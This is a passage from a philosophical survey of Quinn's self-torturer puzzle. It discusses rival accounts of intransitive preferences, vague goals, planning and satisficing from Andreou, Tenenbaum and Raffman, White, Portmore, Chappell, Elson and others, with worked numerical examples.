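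On this view, the writer is irrational at the moment because of the longer course of action she is in the middle of. Andreou therefore accepts non-supervenience, but resists the stronger claim that someone could be rational at every moment and still irrational overall. It is unclear whether she can accept one and resist the other, because if irrational periods always contained irrational moments and rational periods never did, the rationality of periods would supervene on that of their moments. Her main point seems to be that we can explain what is wrong with the moment only by looking at the whole course of action.

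Tenenbaum replies that frittering away a life is like killing someone, not like crossing a street. A man can be crossing a street even if he never reaches the other side, but he can't be killing someone, except in a figure of speech, if the other person doesn't die. If the writer pulls herself together, she was not frittering away her life on the evenings she spent watching television. If she never does, it will be true that she was, but this is not settled on the evening itself, so she can't yet be accountable for frittering away her life. Tenenbaum adds that giving up the stronger claim would not do his theory much harm.

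Ordinary speech seems to support Andreou. People say that a man was drinking himself to death until his brother got him into a clinic, and they mean it fairly literally. But the drinker has a settled habit, and the self-torturer may not. A self-torturer at 250 who will in fact go on to 1,000 has so far done only what a sensible man would do, and he is free to stop next week. If he is already ruining his life, something about him now must make that true, such as a firm tendency to take every offer. Andreou does appeal to a person's dispositions. Her point is easier to accept about a man at 600, who has already gone too far and is still going.

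Portmore raises a problem for an earlier version of Andreou's view, on which an action serves a person's concerns well only if it is part of a course of action that serves them well. He imagines Imprudus, for whom 50 is the only good stopping point. Imprudus would stop at 50 if he resolved to, but he won't resolve to, so he will go on to 1,000. His first step is therefore part of a disastrous course of action, which suggests that he ought not to take it. But he clearly ought to go to 50 while resolving to stop there, and he can't do that without taking the first step. Andreou's later version seems to avoid the problem, because she can say that Imprudus is irrational while he takes the step, given what he is in the middle of doing, without condemning the step itself.

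### White's plan that nobody has to make

White thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman can explain why it is irrational to go to setting 1,000, but not how the self-torturer should apply that explanation to the offer in front of him. As White's case of the leaking power plant showed, a person is not always permitted to choose an action just because she has to do things of that kind often enough. The self-torturer therefore needs another reason why he may refuse the money.

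If the self-torturer had planned to stop at 300, he would have a reason to refuse there. But White does not think the solution can depend on a plan the man actually made. A man might set off without one, trusting himself to stop in time, and end up at 1,000 without having broken any plan. His worst mistake can't simply be the lack of a plan, because another man might also set off without one and stop at a sensible point. That second man may have been careless, but he has avoided the worst mistake.

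White's solution is to let the self-torturer advance to the next setting only if he could reasonably have adopted a plan at the start that included that step, whether or not he did. In making a plan, he would have compared each stopping point with all the earlier ones, not just the one immediately below it, and he should go on making those comparisons as he advances.

To show how this might work, White borrows the philosopher Erik Carlson's proposal that the self-torturer should plan to stop at the highest setting he prefers to every lower one. Since his preferences between some settings are unclear, he may need to compare settings further apart, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. Suppose he prefers 300 to every lower setting on this list but clearly prefers some lower setting to 350. Then he should plan to stop at 300. White finds the proposal plausible, but his argument does not depend on its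 details.

On this account, a man who goes to 1,000 makes mistakes in particular weeks. At some point he moves to a setting where the extra money is not worth the extra pain, compared with an earlier setting where he could have stopped. He overlooks this if he compares 301 only with 300. Because that comparison doesn't settle what he should do, he can have good reason to refuse the next $10,000. The rule also gives the right answer about single offers. A man who could choose only between 799 and 800 should choose 800, because he never had the chance to stop at 300.

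### Is the rule made up to fit the puzzle?

White worries that his solution may look ad hoc, because people deciding whether to walk the dog or make coffee first do not ask what they might have planned last week. His rule also makes the self-torturer compare his options with settings he can never return to. This looks like the mistake of continuing to spend on a hopeless venture because of what one has already spent.

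He answers with a general rule, which he tests on other cases. The rule applies when a person could have planned earlier for her current situation, when she knew or should have known that some of the available plans were unreasonable, and when nothing relevant has changed in a way she couldn't have foreseen. She should not perform an action if, among the plans she can still carry out, every plan that includes it would have been unreasonable to adopt and at least one that excludes it would have been reasonable.

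White thinks people seldom notice this rule because it seldom changes what they should do. He could not have planned last week how long to spend on email today. He could have planned last night whether to make coffee before walking the dog, but his reasons would have been the same then as they are this morning. The rule also doesn't usually require people to keep putting money into a failed venture, since planning to do that would not have been sensible.

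In White's test case, a man has promised to pick up some milk on his way home from work. It isn't urgent, so if the nearby shop unexpectedly closes early, he has a good enough excuse to go home without it. Suppose instead that the shop closes at its usual time, while he is having a beer with friends. He did nothing wrong by going for a beer, but he should now walk to a more distant market that stays open late, even though the extra walk would have excused him if the shop had closed early. White's rule explains the difference. The man could have planned to skip the beer, or to have the beer and walk further, but a plan to have the beer and go home without the milk would have been a plan to break his promise.

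The example shows that past choices can affect what someone should do now, even when those choices were innocent and the options are the same. This applies less clearly to the dial, because the man in the example has made a promise to another person, while the self-torturer owes nobody a low setting. White therefore adds an explanation meant to cover both cases. The man who goes home without milk is responsible for the whole sequence, including the beer. Similarly, a self-torturer who moves from 399 to 400 is responsible for going from 0 to 400, even if he never intended it under that description, because he knew at the start that some ways of going on would be crazy. This is close to Andreou's view, but it puts more weight on what the person could have known beforehand and doesn't require a settled habit.

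Portmore objects that this no longer treats rationality as a matter of satisfying one's preferences. Suppose a self-torturer at 900 prefers 901 and doesn't care whether moving there would have fitted into a sensible plan. Portmore asks why a plan he never made should count against the move. White could reply that the plan only reflects the man's other preferences, since he would rather have stopped at 300 than be anywhere near 900. This is a good reply for a man who is about to leave the acceptable range, but at 900 it is too late to carry out any of the reasonable plans. White recognizes this problem and suggests comparing the remaining plans to see which would have been less unreasonable, but he doubts that anyone could do this for plans to stop at 998 and at 999. He leaves open whether the man could apply the rule from a later starting point, for instance by asking what it would have been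 reasonable to plan when he was at 600.

### Portmore on better options that one ought not to take

Portmore assumes, as Quinn did, that only the self-torturer's preferences matter, and grants that each step would satisfy them better than stopping. But he denies that the self-torturer therefore ought to take every step. On his view, nobody ought to do something she could do only by responding badly to her reasons. Suppose daily vitamins do make people live longer, and Portmore would benefit from believing it. He thinks he ought not to form the belief if he could do so only by mistaking a correlation for a cause, even though having it would be best.

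Portmore applies this to a man called Quintin, who has resolved to stop at 50 and now reached it. Quintin could get to 51 by accidentally flicking the dial, but he can't choose to have an accident. The only other way to get there is to reopen his resolution because he wants another $10,000. He made the resolution to protect himself from that temptation, and nothing relevant has changed since, so Portmore thinks it would be irrational to reopen it. Portmore also says that if Quintin could take a pill that would cause him to advance, he should take it, because 51 is better. It is hard to see why Quintin should take the pill when he shouldn't turn the dial, since if he takes it to get the extra money, he seems to be giving in to the same temptation.

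Portmore also has an answer for people who never make a plan. He thinks the self-torturer must resolve to stop at some good stopping point once going on without a resolution would risk overshooting them all. If he fails to do so, he acts wrongly every time he advances afterwards. Portmore can therefore say that a man who drifts to 1,000 acted wrongly in particular weeks, whereas Tenenbaum says only that he acted wrongly over the whole period.

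But when a resolution becomes necessary seems as vague as the acceptable range. The man can always tell himself that he will make it next week, and one week's delay never seems to make the difference. The original puzzle therefore applies to the resolution too. On Tenenbaum's description, the man had to make up his mind at some point, though not in any particular week.

### Judging each moment by itself

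Some philosophers would reject the search for a standard that covers the whole series. They think the rationality of an action depends only on the attitudes a person has when she acts, a view that Tenenbaum calls "time-slice theory" and Brian Hedden prominently defends. Others, including Michael Bratman and Richard Holton, think it can also depend on what the person did or intended earlier. Tenenbaum's own view differs from both. If he was writing a book from 2010 to 2020, the question is whether he pursued it rationally throughout that period, not whether his attitudes at one time fitted his earlier ones.

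The time-slice view is appealing because the self-torturer can only ever decide what to do now. Telling him at 600 that he should have stopped at 300 doesn't help him. The amnesiac case doesn't refute the view, because the original self-torturer knows that more offers will come and the amnesiac doesn't, which is a difference in their present attitudes.

A time-slice theorist has a harder time with two men who have the same knowledge and preferences, one of whom stops at 300 while the other goes on to 1,000. She might say that both were irrational from the start because their preferences are cyclic, but then she can't criticize the man in agony any more than the man who stopped earlier. If instead she finds nothing wrong with any of the choices, she has to treat him like a crowd of strangers who each made a sensible decision and together produced a disaster. Unlike a crowd, the self-torturer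 made all the decisions himself and knew throughout where they were leading. She could also argue that he should have stopped at a particular setting, but then she would need to show that such a setting exists.

MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, accepts that the man in agony need not have been irrational. He argues that it isn't irrational to have preferences like the self-torturer's or to act on them. As Tenenbaum and Raffman explain his proposal, someone with cyclic preferences who always faces two options can always take the one he prefers. He may end up somewhere he would pay to leave, but this is just a consequence of having such preferences. MacIntosh likewise concludes that apparent procrastinators whose preferences have this structure are not imprudent to delay, and so are not really procrastinating.

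Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that cyclic preferences may not be irrational, but they reply that MacIntosh considers only how the self-torturer compares two settings at a time. The self-torturer also has attitudes to the series as a whole. He regards some of the outcomes as clearly unacceptable, and if he could choose once from all the settings, he would never choose the last. This reply seems right. The man at setting 1,000 knew he could have had $3,000,000 and a dull ache, which he would much prefer to what he got. If he was not irrational, it is hard to think of anyone whose failure to achieve his own goals is irrational.

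MacIntosh also doubts that the man Quinn describes is possible. He argues that the case is intelligible only if it involves no vagueness and the man's preferences are transitive. The self-torturer would then like at least one setting as much as any other, and if he went past all such settings, he would be showing ordinary weakness of will.

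## Is there a best stopping point after all?

If MacIntosh is right that the self-torturer's preferences must be transitive, the dial has at least one best setting, and the man should go there and stop. The standard theory of rational choice would treat the case this way. If every setting has a utility, and setting 0 has a higher utility than setting 1,000, then at least one step on the way up must make him worse off.

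Someone who thinks the self-torturer's cyclic preferences are reasonable will deny that every setting has a utility. So a defender of a best stopping point has to explain why no step looks like a mistake when the self-torturer considers it by itself.

### Differences he can't feel side by side

Perhaps the self-torturer is wrong about how neighbouring settings feel. In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Arntzenius and McCarthy set out to show where Quinn's argument fails. As Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Arntzenius and McCarthy's proposal, the self-torturer has a trial period in which he experiences the settings many times in different orders. Each time, he describes what he feels as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Afterwards he sees how often he used each description at each setting.

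He can easily tell 0 from 1,000, so these frequencies must change somewhere along the dial, and so must differ between some neighbouring settings. For example, he might call the pain "slightly painful" on 96.3% of occasions at one setting and 96% at the next, and call it moderate the rest of the time. Arntzenius and McCarthy think he would be unreasonable not to treat this difference as evidence that the second setting hurts more. He should therefore expect a little more pain there, and at some point on the dial the extra pain will outweigh the value of another $10,000 to him.

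Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) develop the idea in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* by treating the frequencies as estimates of how likely he is to be in a certain level of pain at any given time. At setting 10, say, he has an 18% chance of slight discomfort and otherwise feels none. At setting 11 the chance is 19%. He has to decide whether to accept that extra percentage point of risk for $10,000.

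Seen this way, a step can add quite a lot of pain. Suppose the earlier figures of 96.3% and 96% describe how he spends his waking hours. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is just under three minutes in a sixteen-hour day. Over forty years, that adds up to about 700 hours of moderate pain instead of slight pain, for which he receives roughly $14 an hour. Some people would accept that trade, but it isn't obviously a good one.

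Voorhoeve and Binmore explain how two settings could differ even though he can't feel any difference between them. They compare him to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. If someone raises the voltage by tiny amounts, the reading will at some point jump from 0 to 1, although the meter is too crude to measure any of the increases. They add that comparing two settings directly may hide a difference. If he alternates between 750 and 751, he might call each "very great pain" exactly half the time. If he comes to each straight from 0, he might use those words 49% of the time at 750 and 51% at 751.

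To exclude discoveries of this kind, Quinn proposed a case in which the man can't distinguish neighbouring settings even by triangulation, which means comparing both with a third. Tenenbaum and Raffman show that such a case is impossible. Suppose he can't tell 0 from 1 or 1 from 2. If triangulation never helps, 0 and 1 must compare in the same way with every other setting, including 2. Since he can't tell 1 from 2, he can't tell 0 from 2 either. The same reasoning applies to 3, 4 and every later setting, so he can't tell 0 from 1,000.

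Both sides agree that he could detect some of the differences indirectly. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that he has to care about them. He may care only about how he feels now, and even if he would describe two settings differently at other times, that doesn't mean he feels any difference now.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell takes the opposite view in a 2011 blog post with the same title as Quinn's article, *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. He says that "feels the same" can mean either that a person can't tell two experiences apart or that the experiences really have the same felt quality. Only the second relation has to be transitive. So one setting can be more painful than another even if the man can't tell. Chappell concludes that the man faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty, because he knows that there is a best setting but not which one it is.

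A reader of another of Chappell's posts, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), questioned whether such differences matter. Two nearly identical pictures in a spot-the-difference puzzle produce different experiences, the reader argued, but it is unclear why people should care about a difference they can't find. Chappell asked him to imagine someone so bad at introspection that he reports no change even when his pain increases considerably. The increase still seems bad for him, because he feels more pain.

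Chappell seems right about this, particularly when the man will wear the device for decades. But hidden pain can't be the whole explanation, since the puzzle also arises when each increase in pain is just noticeable. The man then knows that every step hurts a little more, and he still wants to take it.

### Judging by similarity

Voorhoeve and Binmore have a separate explanation for the noticeable steps. They think the self-torturer uses a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein found in many people's decisions. When two options differ in several respects, a person first checks whether one is better in every respect. If not, she looks for a respect in which they are nearly the same, ignores it, and decides by the rest. She weighs the options against each other only if neither step settles the choice.

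The shortcut saves effort, but it can produce a loop of preferences. Suppose an employer scores three job applicants for intelligence and experience, and treats a difference of one point as no difference. Ann scores 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, Beth scores 3 and 4, and Carol scores 4 and 2. Ann and Beth are about equally intelligent, so the employer prefers Ann for her experience, and prefers Beth to Carol for the same reason. But Ann and Carol differ noticeably in both respects. If the employer decides such cases by intelligence, she prefers Carol to Ann.

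The self-torturer does much the same. When he compares 300 with 301, the pain is similar and the money is not, so he ignores the pain, as he does at every later step. When he compares 0 with 1,000, the difference in pain is too large to ignore, and he prefers 0. Tversky gave people choices arranged this way, and when he told them that their preferences had run in a loop, they typically said they must have made a mistake.

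Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest correcting the mistake by putting a price on each setting; the best setting is the one with the highest price. The self-torturer asks how much money he would need at setting 0 to be as well off as he would be at, say, setting 11 with its $110,000. Perhaps the answer is $60,000. He might also decide that he would pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to 749 and receive $7,490,000. He should price settings that are far apart, so that he isn't tempted to ignore the pain, and then repeat the exercise from another starting point, such as 1,000, to see whether he gets the same ranking. If he doesn't, he has to decide which of his answers he trusts more.

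Tenenbaum and Raffman are not persuaded that the self-torturer is using a shortcut badly. A shortcut goes wrong when it gives the wrong answer, but his preferences are his basic attitudes to trading pain for money, not guesses about some further fact. Anyone who thinks he has failed to find the correct rate of exchange needs to say what makes it correct. They also point out that with many familiar biases, people can see what to change once they understand their mistake, whereas people who understand the self-torturer's loop still don't know which preference to give up.

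Voorhoeve and Binmore could answer that the correct rate is the one he would settle on after making all these comparisons and removing the inconsistencies. This is a sensible account of how people discover what they want, and I suspect it would narrow most people's choice a good deal. It is less likely to lead to a single setting. A man who thinks setting 300 is worth about $1,200,000 to him can hardly say whether 301 is worth a few hundred dollars more or less than that. His answers would probably vary by more than a few hundred dollars from one day to the next.

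### A cigarette with a constant risk

Tenenbaum and Raffman's main objection to Arntzenius and McCarthy is that a similar puzzle arises when nothing is hidden. Many smokers believe that the pleasure of a lifetime's smoking doesn't make up for disease and an early death. Yet each time they would rather have the next cigarette than not, since one cigarette makes so little difference. (Tenenbaum and Raffman set aside the fact that smoking is addictive.)

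If smoke damages the lungs cumulatively, the smoker is like the self-torturer, and at some point the damage from the next cigarette might outweigh the pleasure. Suppose instead that every cigarette is equally enjoyable and carries the same small chance of causing a mutation that leads to cancer, regardless of how many came before it. Then the smoker faces the same choice each time, so it makes no sense to look for a tipping point. As long as his preferences stay the same and he isn't indifferent, then according to the standard theory, he should either smoke at every opportunity or never smoke at all.

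Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to accept. To them, someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to avoid too great a risk seems perfectly rational. So does a parent who once skips the car seat on a short trip, or a driver who once speeds slightly to get to a meeting. The standard theory permits these choices only for people who would make them every time. Tenenbaum and Raffman also mention that experts sometimes suggest frequent flyers should perhaps choose a pat-down over an airport body scan, though each scan carries the same small risk for them as for anyone else.

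The case does show that Arntzenius and McCarthy's explanation is not general. But it doesn't show that the standard theory leads a smoker step by step into a life he would reject. Let b be the pleasure of one cigarette, p the chance that it causes cancer, and C the harm of cancer. The expected harm of one cigarette is pC. The chance of getting cancer from N cigarettes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than Np. So if one cigarette is worth smoking, then b > pC, and

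Nb > NpC ≥ [1 − (1 − p)^N]C

The pleasure of all N cigarettes is therefore greater than their total expected harm. Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing cancer, and that cancer is as bad as losing 50,000 units of pleasure. The expected harm of one cigarette is then one unit. A person who smokes 200,000 cigarettes, about a pack a day for 27 years, has a 98% chance of cancer and an expected loss of roughly 49,000 units. If each cigarette gives him two units of pleasure, he gets 400,000 units in all, and on these figures he should smoke every one. If he is right to reject the whole series, each cigarette must give him less than a quarter of a unit, so he should have refused the first.

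A smoker who adds up pleasures and harms in this way can't approve of each cigarette and disapprove of all of them together. If he thinks he does both, he is probably treating a very small risk as no risk.

Chappell makes the same point without involving chance in *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016). He replaces the money with a short burst of euphoria at each turn of the dial. If every turn has the same value, and a thousand turns would be terrible overall, then the first turn is bad overall too. One reader objected that pleasure may become less valuable the more of it a person has. Chappell doubted that the hundredth burst would be any worse than the tenth, but he offered another version in which each turn relieves a migraine for the rest of the day.

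That leaves the person who smokes a few cigarettes and quits. The standard theory can justify her choice if the first few are worth more to her, perhaps because they are a novelty. But Tenenbaum and Raffman stipulate that they are not, which makes her choice harder to understand. If she stops after fifty, she refuses the same pleasure at the same risk that she has accepted fifty times. She might say that she was prepared to run the total risk of fifty cigarettes and no more. That is a natural reason, but the standard theory excludes it because only the risks still ahead of her count. Whether this is a fault in the theory depends on whether people can reasonably care about the total risk they run over their lives, and I don't think the example settles that question.

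The dial differs from the smoking case because money usually becomes less valuable to a person as he gets richer. One of Chappell's readers remarks that $10,000 would pay off half his student debt, which would be worth a little pain, but that it would mean much less to a millionaire. So the standard theory can recommend the first steps on the dial but not the later ones. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer might regret ever starting before he reached the step at which the money stopped being worth the pain. But this can't happen if his preferences have utilities, because if every step up to 600 had been an improvement, he would be better off at 600 than at 0 and would have no wish to go back.

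### Is the goal vague, or does it come in degrees?

In *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), Chappell applies this arithmetic to a hundred steps whose combined pain outweighs the $1,000,000 they earn. On average, a step then does more harm than good. If all the steps have equal value, each is a mistake. If the early ones were worthwhile because money mattered more then, or the pain was growing more slowly, at least the hundredth is a mistake.

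Chappell thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman miss this because they treat the self-torturer's interest in avoiding pain as an interest in staying on one side of a vague boundary. Suppose a life is clearly "relatively pain-free" up to about twenty increments of pain and clearly not by twenty-five. Chappell says that the amount of pain is what matters, so it would be absurd to mind going from 19 to 25 more than going from 0 to 19 just because the smaller increase crosses the boundary of an English phrase.

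Chappell's 2013 post gives the general argument. He holds that only our rough descriptions of the world are vague, not the world itself. Since people care about the world rather than the descriptions, he concludes that nothing that fundamentally matters is vague. The philosopher Julia Nefsky had suggested there might be no sharp boundary between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that can't, so that no single extra fish makes the difference. Chappell replies that even if "healthy population" is vague, the number of offspring the fish will have is not. He argues that each fish caught, or every few, makes the population's prospects slightly worse.

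*Do we have Vague Projects?* treats a night's sleep the same way. A person who says she wants a restful night really wants a more restful night rather than a less restful one, and she trades this against the pleasure of staying up. The paper allows one possible exception. A child on her first flight may want to be inside a cloud just because clouds are wonderful, and it might be vague whether the plane was ever completely inside one.

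There may be more serious exceptions. One of Chappell's readers raised another of Nefsky's examples, in which two people have an equal claim to millions of gallons of water. It doesn't matter at all if one of them gets an extra drop, because they only need to get roughly equal amounts, and "roughly equal" is vague. Chappell suggests that each drop might make the division very slightly less fair, but he concedes that this is a better case for his opponents than pain.

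Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, takes a similar view of pain. He asks whether it can be rational to want something vague for its own sake, assuming there are vague things to want. Suppose sensations have exact degrees of painfulness, but it is vague how painful a sensation must be to count as pain. Then someone who wants there to be no pain could get her wish if her sensations became less painful, or if the cut-off for "pain" turned out to be higher. It would be bizarre to care about the cut-off. Spencer doesn't conclude that such a desire must be irrational, and he thinks other vague things may well matter. For example, it isn't bizarre to prefer a true belief to a false one, even if they are alike in every precise respect.

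I think this is a real difficulty for Tenenbaum and Raffman. They can reply that their self-torturer doesn't care about the phrase "relatively pain-free" and that past a certain region of pain, money no longer compensates him as it did before. But Chappell can accept that too. Pain may get worse slowly at first and quickly later, so a person could sensibly mind the six increments from 19 to 25 more than the first nineteen because of the pain they add. There would still be a first step that wasn't worth the money.

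Even so, a graded goal doesn't guarantee a single best setting. The self-torturer also needs a rate at which to trade pain for money. Chappell allows that the two may not be perfectly comparable, and that there may be a range of permissible ways to weigh them. He thinks a person can be rational if he uses any one of these consistently. Suppose one permissible weighting makes 250 the best setting and another makes it 350. Once the self-torturer adopts either weighting, he can work out where to stop, but he has no better reason to adopt one than the other.

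### The shepherd and his cairn

Elson argues that even a vague goal can have a best stopping point, though the location of that point is itself vague. He begins with an example from Richard Tuck about a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that will guide him in the hills. In the morning, the shepherd reasons that one stone can't make the difference between having a cairn at nightfall and not having one, so he might as well put off looking for the first stone. The same reasoning applies to the second and the third, so he never starts.

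Elson first makes the case precise. A cairn needs exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units to the shepherd. Each stone takes 30 minutes to move, so he misses an episode of his favourite television show and loses 4 units. There are ten hours until nightfall, and once he starts he can't stop. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then move 15 stones, which gives him 200 − 60 = 140 units. If he starts at once, he will move 20 stones, five more than he needs, and get 120. If he waits three hours, he will have time for only 14, so he will lose 56 units and have no cairn.

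The standard theory gives the right answer here. It implies that, at each half-hourly choice, the shepherd should wait unless this is his last chance to start and still build the cairn, which is true at exactly one time. Any work before then would be unnecessary, and after then it is too late to build the cairn, so he may as well watch television.

Now suppose it is vague how many stones make a cairn. The shepherd's argument for waiting depends on the principle that if n stones make a cairn, so do n − 1. As in the paradox of the heap, the principle sounds right but can't hold for every n, since 20 stones make a cairn and 5 don't. Some philosophers think there is no fact about what the minimum is. Others think there is a sharp minimum that nobody can know. Elson points out that both groups reject the principle. So it isn't true that the shepherd always does better by waiting, and although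 it is vague when he should begin, the standard theory doesn't imply that he should wait all day.

Tenenbaum and Raffman say in a footnote that the self-torturer's problem is more than a sorites, because he has to decide at each step whether the money makes up for the pain. Elson agrees that the man isn't looking for the last bearable pain, since he should stop long before that. But it can also be unclear whether a step is worth the money, because some steps are borderline cases.

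He explains the difference between the two examples by distinguishing two sorts of desire. A binary desire is either satisfied or not, like the desire to go to Churchill, Manitoba, to see the polar bears. An essentially comparative desire is for more of something, with no level at which more stops being better. Someone who simply prefers seeing larger mammals, for example, would rather see a polar bear than a wildcat, and an elephant than a polar bear. The shepherd has a binary desire for a cairn, although it is vague what would satisfy it. The self-torturer has comparative desires for more money and less pain. This is why the shepherd should give up once it is too late, while the self-torturer still has good reason to avoid further pain.

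### How the peak becomes a zone

Elson models the self-torturer's situation with two curves. At setting n, the money adds 5n units of value, and the pain subtracts about 1.33 to the power n. So each payment adds the same amount, but each step hurts more than the one before. With these numbers, which Elson chose for convenience, the best setting is 10.

| Setting | Value of money | Cost of pain | Net value |
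|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 100 | 305.4 | −205.4 |

(The formula gives a small cost at setting 0, where there should be none. Subtracting 1 from every cost would correct this without moving the peak.)

Up to 10, the extra money is worth more than the extra pain. After 10 it is worth less, though the man is still better off than at the start until he passes 15. On the full dial, the peak would be much further along, perhaps around 300. According to the standard theory, he should advance to the peak and then stop.

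A real person's attitudes to pain and money are not this exact. Suppose any figure from 1.25 to 1.40 would fit the self-torturer's attitudes as well as 1.33 does. At 1.40 the best setting is 8, and at 1.25 it is 14. So each setting from 8 to 14 is best on some figure in that range, but none is best on all of them. He should clearly go on from 7, because 8 is better on every figure in the range, and he should clearly not go from 14 to 15.

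According to Elson, the argument that leads the self-torturer to 1,000 depends on a principle like the shepherd's: if one setting isn't the best, the next one isn't either. In the precise model, this is false for 9 and 10. In the vague version, it is false for some pair of adjacent settings in the zone, but which pair is indeterminate or unknowable. So he doesn't always do better by advancing.

A reviewer of Elson's paper objected that this principle is much less tempting than the one about heaps. Elson answers that people find it just as hard to believe that any particular step is the first bad one, which he says amounts to accepting the principle. He also expects the borderline zone to be wide. If the borderline cases of "cairn" span only about five stones and still trap the shepherd, it is not surprising that a zone on a thousand-step dial traps the self-torturer.

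### What should he do inside the zone?

If there is a sharp best setting that nobody can know, the self-torturer has to act in ignorance, as people often do. His ignorance is unusual only because it concerns his own preferences. For the case where there is no fact about which setting is best, Elson compares him to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Elson thinks the self-torturer should simply pick a setting inside the zone, where each setting is neither definitely the best nor definitely not the best, because stopping outside it would definitely miss the best setting.

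So Elson gives much the same practical advice as Tenenbaum and Raffman. On both views, the self-torturer must stop somewhere in a range of settings that has no sharp boundaries, and nothing singles out the setting he picks. They disagree about what makes it reasonable to stop. For Tenenbaum and Raffman, the self-torturer at setting 300 would prefer to go on but has permission to refuse. Elson thinks he needs no such permission, because it isn't clearly true that 301 would be better for him.

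Elson admits that it isn't always right to prefer an unclear result to a definite failure to do the best. If one option makes it indeterminate whether a person gets 100 units or 10, while another definitely gives her 80, she should take the 80. One natural explanation is that she should average the possible answers as if they were equally likely, which gives 55, less than 80. Elson doesn't think such considerations apply to the dial, and he cites Robert Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) as representative of the view that such averaging can't be justified.

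But they may apply to the dial. With the lower of the two extreme figures for pain in the example above, stopping at 14 is worth 47 units and is the best the man can do. With the higher one, it is worth −41, so he would have done better never to begin. Stopping at 10 is worth about 41 with the lower figure and 21 with the higher. The average is about 31 for setting 10 and only 3 for setting 14.

Most people would surely tell him to stop nearer 10, even though 14 has as good a claim as 10 to be a borderline case of the best setting. If averaging is legitimate, it easily explains this advice, but it also means he shouldn't stop just anywhere in the zone. If Williams is right and averaging is not legitimate, Elson must either find another reason to prefer the middle of the zone or accept that 14 is just as good a choice. Even if averaging is legitimate, it wouldn't restore a sharp best setting,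 because it would be vague how much weight to give each figure.

The philosopher Ruth Chang doubts that cases like this are cases of vagueness. *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* discusses comparisons in which neither option seems better, yet the two don't seem equally good. Chang argues that if the trouble were only vagueness, an arbitrary decision would end it. If people agreed to call a man bald when he has fewer than 10,000 hairs, that would settle whether a man with 9,000 is bald. But she thinks a hard comparison leaves a question open even after such a stipulation. The self-torturer could likewise declare that 300 is the best trade between money and pain and still wonder whether it is. If he would be right to wonder, Elson's account is incomplete.

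### Steps that make no difference at all

Elson acknowledges another limit of his model, which assumes that each step hurts at least slightly more than the last. If a step is imperceptible, he finds it hard to see what could justify refusing $10,000 to take it, since pain is bad only because of how it feels. He doubts that neighbouring settings could all be indistinguishable, but he doesn't try to resolve the question.

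The results about triangulation and frequencies help him only in part. They show that at least one step must add pain, but most steps may still add none. As Voorhoeve and Binmore observe, if the dial has far more settings than there are levels of discomfort, neighbouring settings may often feel exactly the same. Suppose the pain increases only at every tenth setting. The man would then be $10,000 better off after each of the nine painless steps, and perhaps worse off after the tenth. The best place to stop would be just before one of the increases, and a man who stopped anywhere else would have turned down money he could have had without extra pain. He couldn't find that place by comparing each setting with the next, since even the tenth step might feel the same to him. Elson thinks that nobody has yet given a full account of the self-torturer's problem, whether or not it is a version of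 the sorites.

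## Which stopping points are acceptable, and does it matter that the choice among them is arbitrary?

If no setting on the dial is best, the self-torturer needs some other standard for where he may stop. White mentions a minimal one, that he should stop before he would definitely rather return the money and remove the device. On the figures used so far, this rules out settings of 600 and above. But it may allow 550, where he is in considerable pain and hardly better off than when he was poor and comfortable.

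Tenenbaum sets a stricter condition, that the stopping point must be good enough for each of the man's goals. Settling for what is good enough is called satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced to describe how people with limited time and information make decisions. Someone selling a house, for example, may take the first decent offer because waiting for the best one would take too long and be too stressful. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum gives a different reason for satisficing. He thinks even a person with unlimited time and intelligence would have to satisfice if her goals were vague, because there would be no best result.

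### Why settle for satisfactory?

Andreou agrees that the self-torturer can't get the best result, but she doesn't think he may therefore settle for one that is merely good enough. She imagines a self-torturer who stays at 0 because he finds his life there satisfactory, although he could easily reach a higher setting where he would find it great. This seems irrational, even if no setting is best.

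Her objection depends on a distinction between two ways of judging options. A person can rank options against each other, as in preferring one restaurant to another, or place each one in a category, such as "terrible", "satisfactory" or "great". The self-torturer's rankings run in a loop, so there is always another setting he prefers. But Andreou points out that there need not always be another setting in a higher category. There may be only a few categories, with the settings rising through them to "great" and then sinking back to "terrible".

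She proposes that a person should end up with an option that nothing outranks, if there is one. If every option has another ranked above it, an option is acceptable only if it falls squarely within the highest category represented among the options.

The first part applies to Larry, an example Andreou takes from Tenenbaum. Larry is deciding whether to become a professional footballer or a stay-at-home father, and he can't rank either life above the other or call them equal. He buys a ball and net for $200, then ten minutes later decides to stay at home instead. Tenenbaum thinks Larry is not irrational, as long as he doesn't do this so often that he runs short of money. Andreou thinks he has made a mistake, because he could have had the same life and kept his $200.

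The self-torturer needs the second part of the rule because he would always prefer some other setting to the one where he stops. The categories in this table are stipulated to match the running example.

| Stopping point | His judgement of it | Acceptable under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 100 | Satisfactory | No |
| About 100 to 200 | Good | No |
| About 200 to 400 | Great | Yes, except near the edges |
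| About 400 to 500 | Good | No |
| About 500 to 600 | Satisfactory | No |
| About 600 to 800 | Bad | No |
| About 800 to 1,000 | Terrible | No |

He should therefore pass through the satisfactory and good settings and stop at a great one. He may stop at 300 even though he prefers 301, because both are clearly great and, if he were at 301, he would likewise prefer the next setting.

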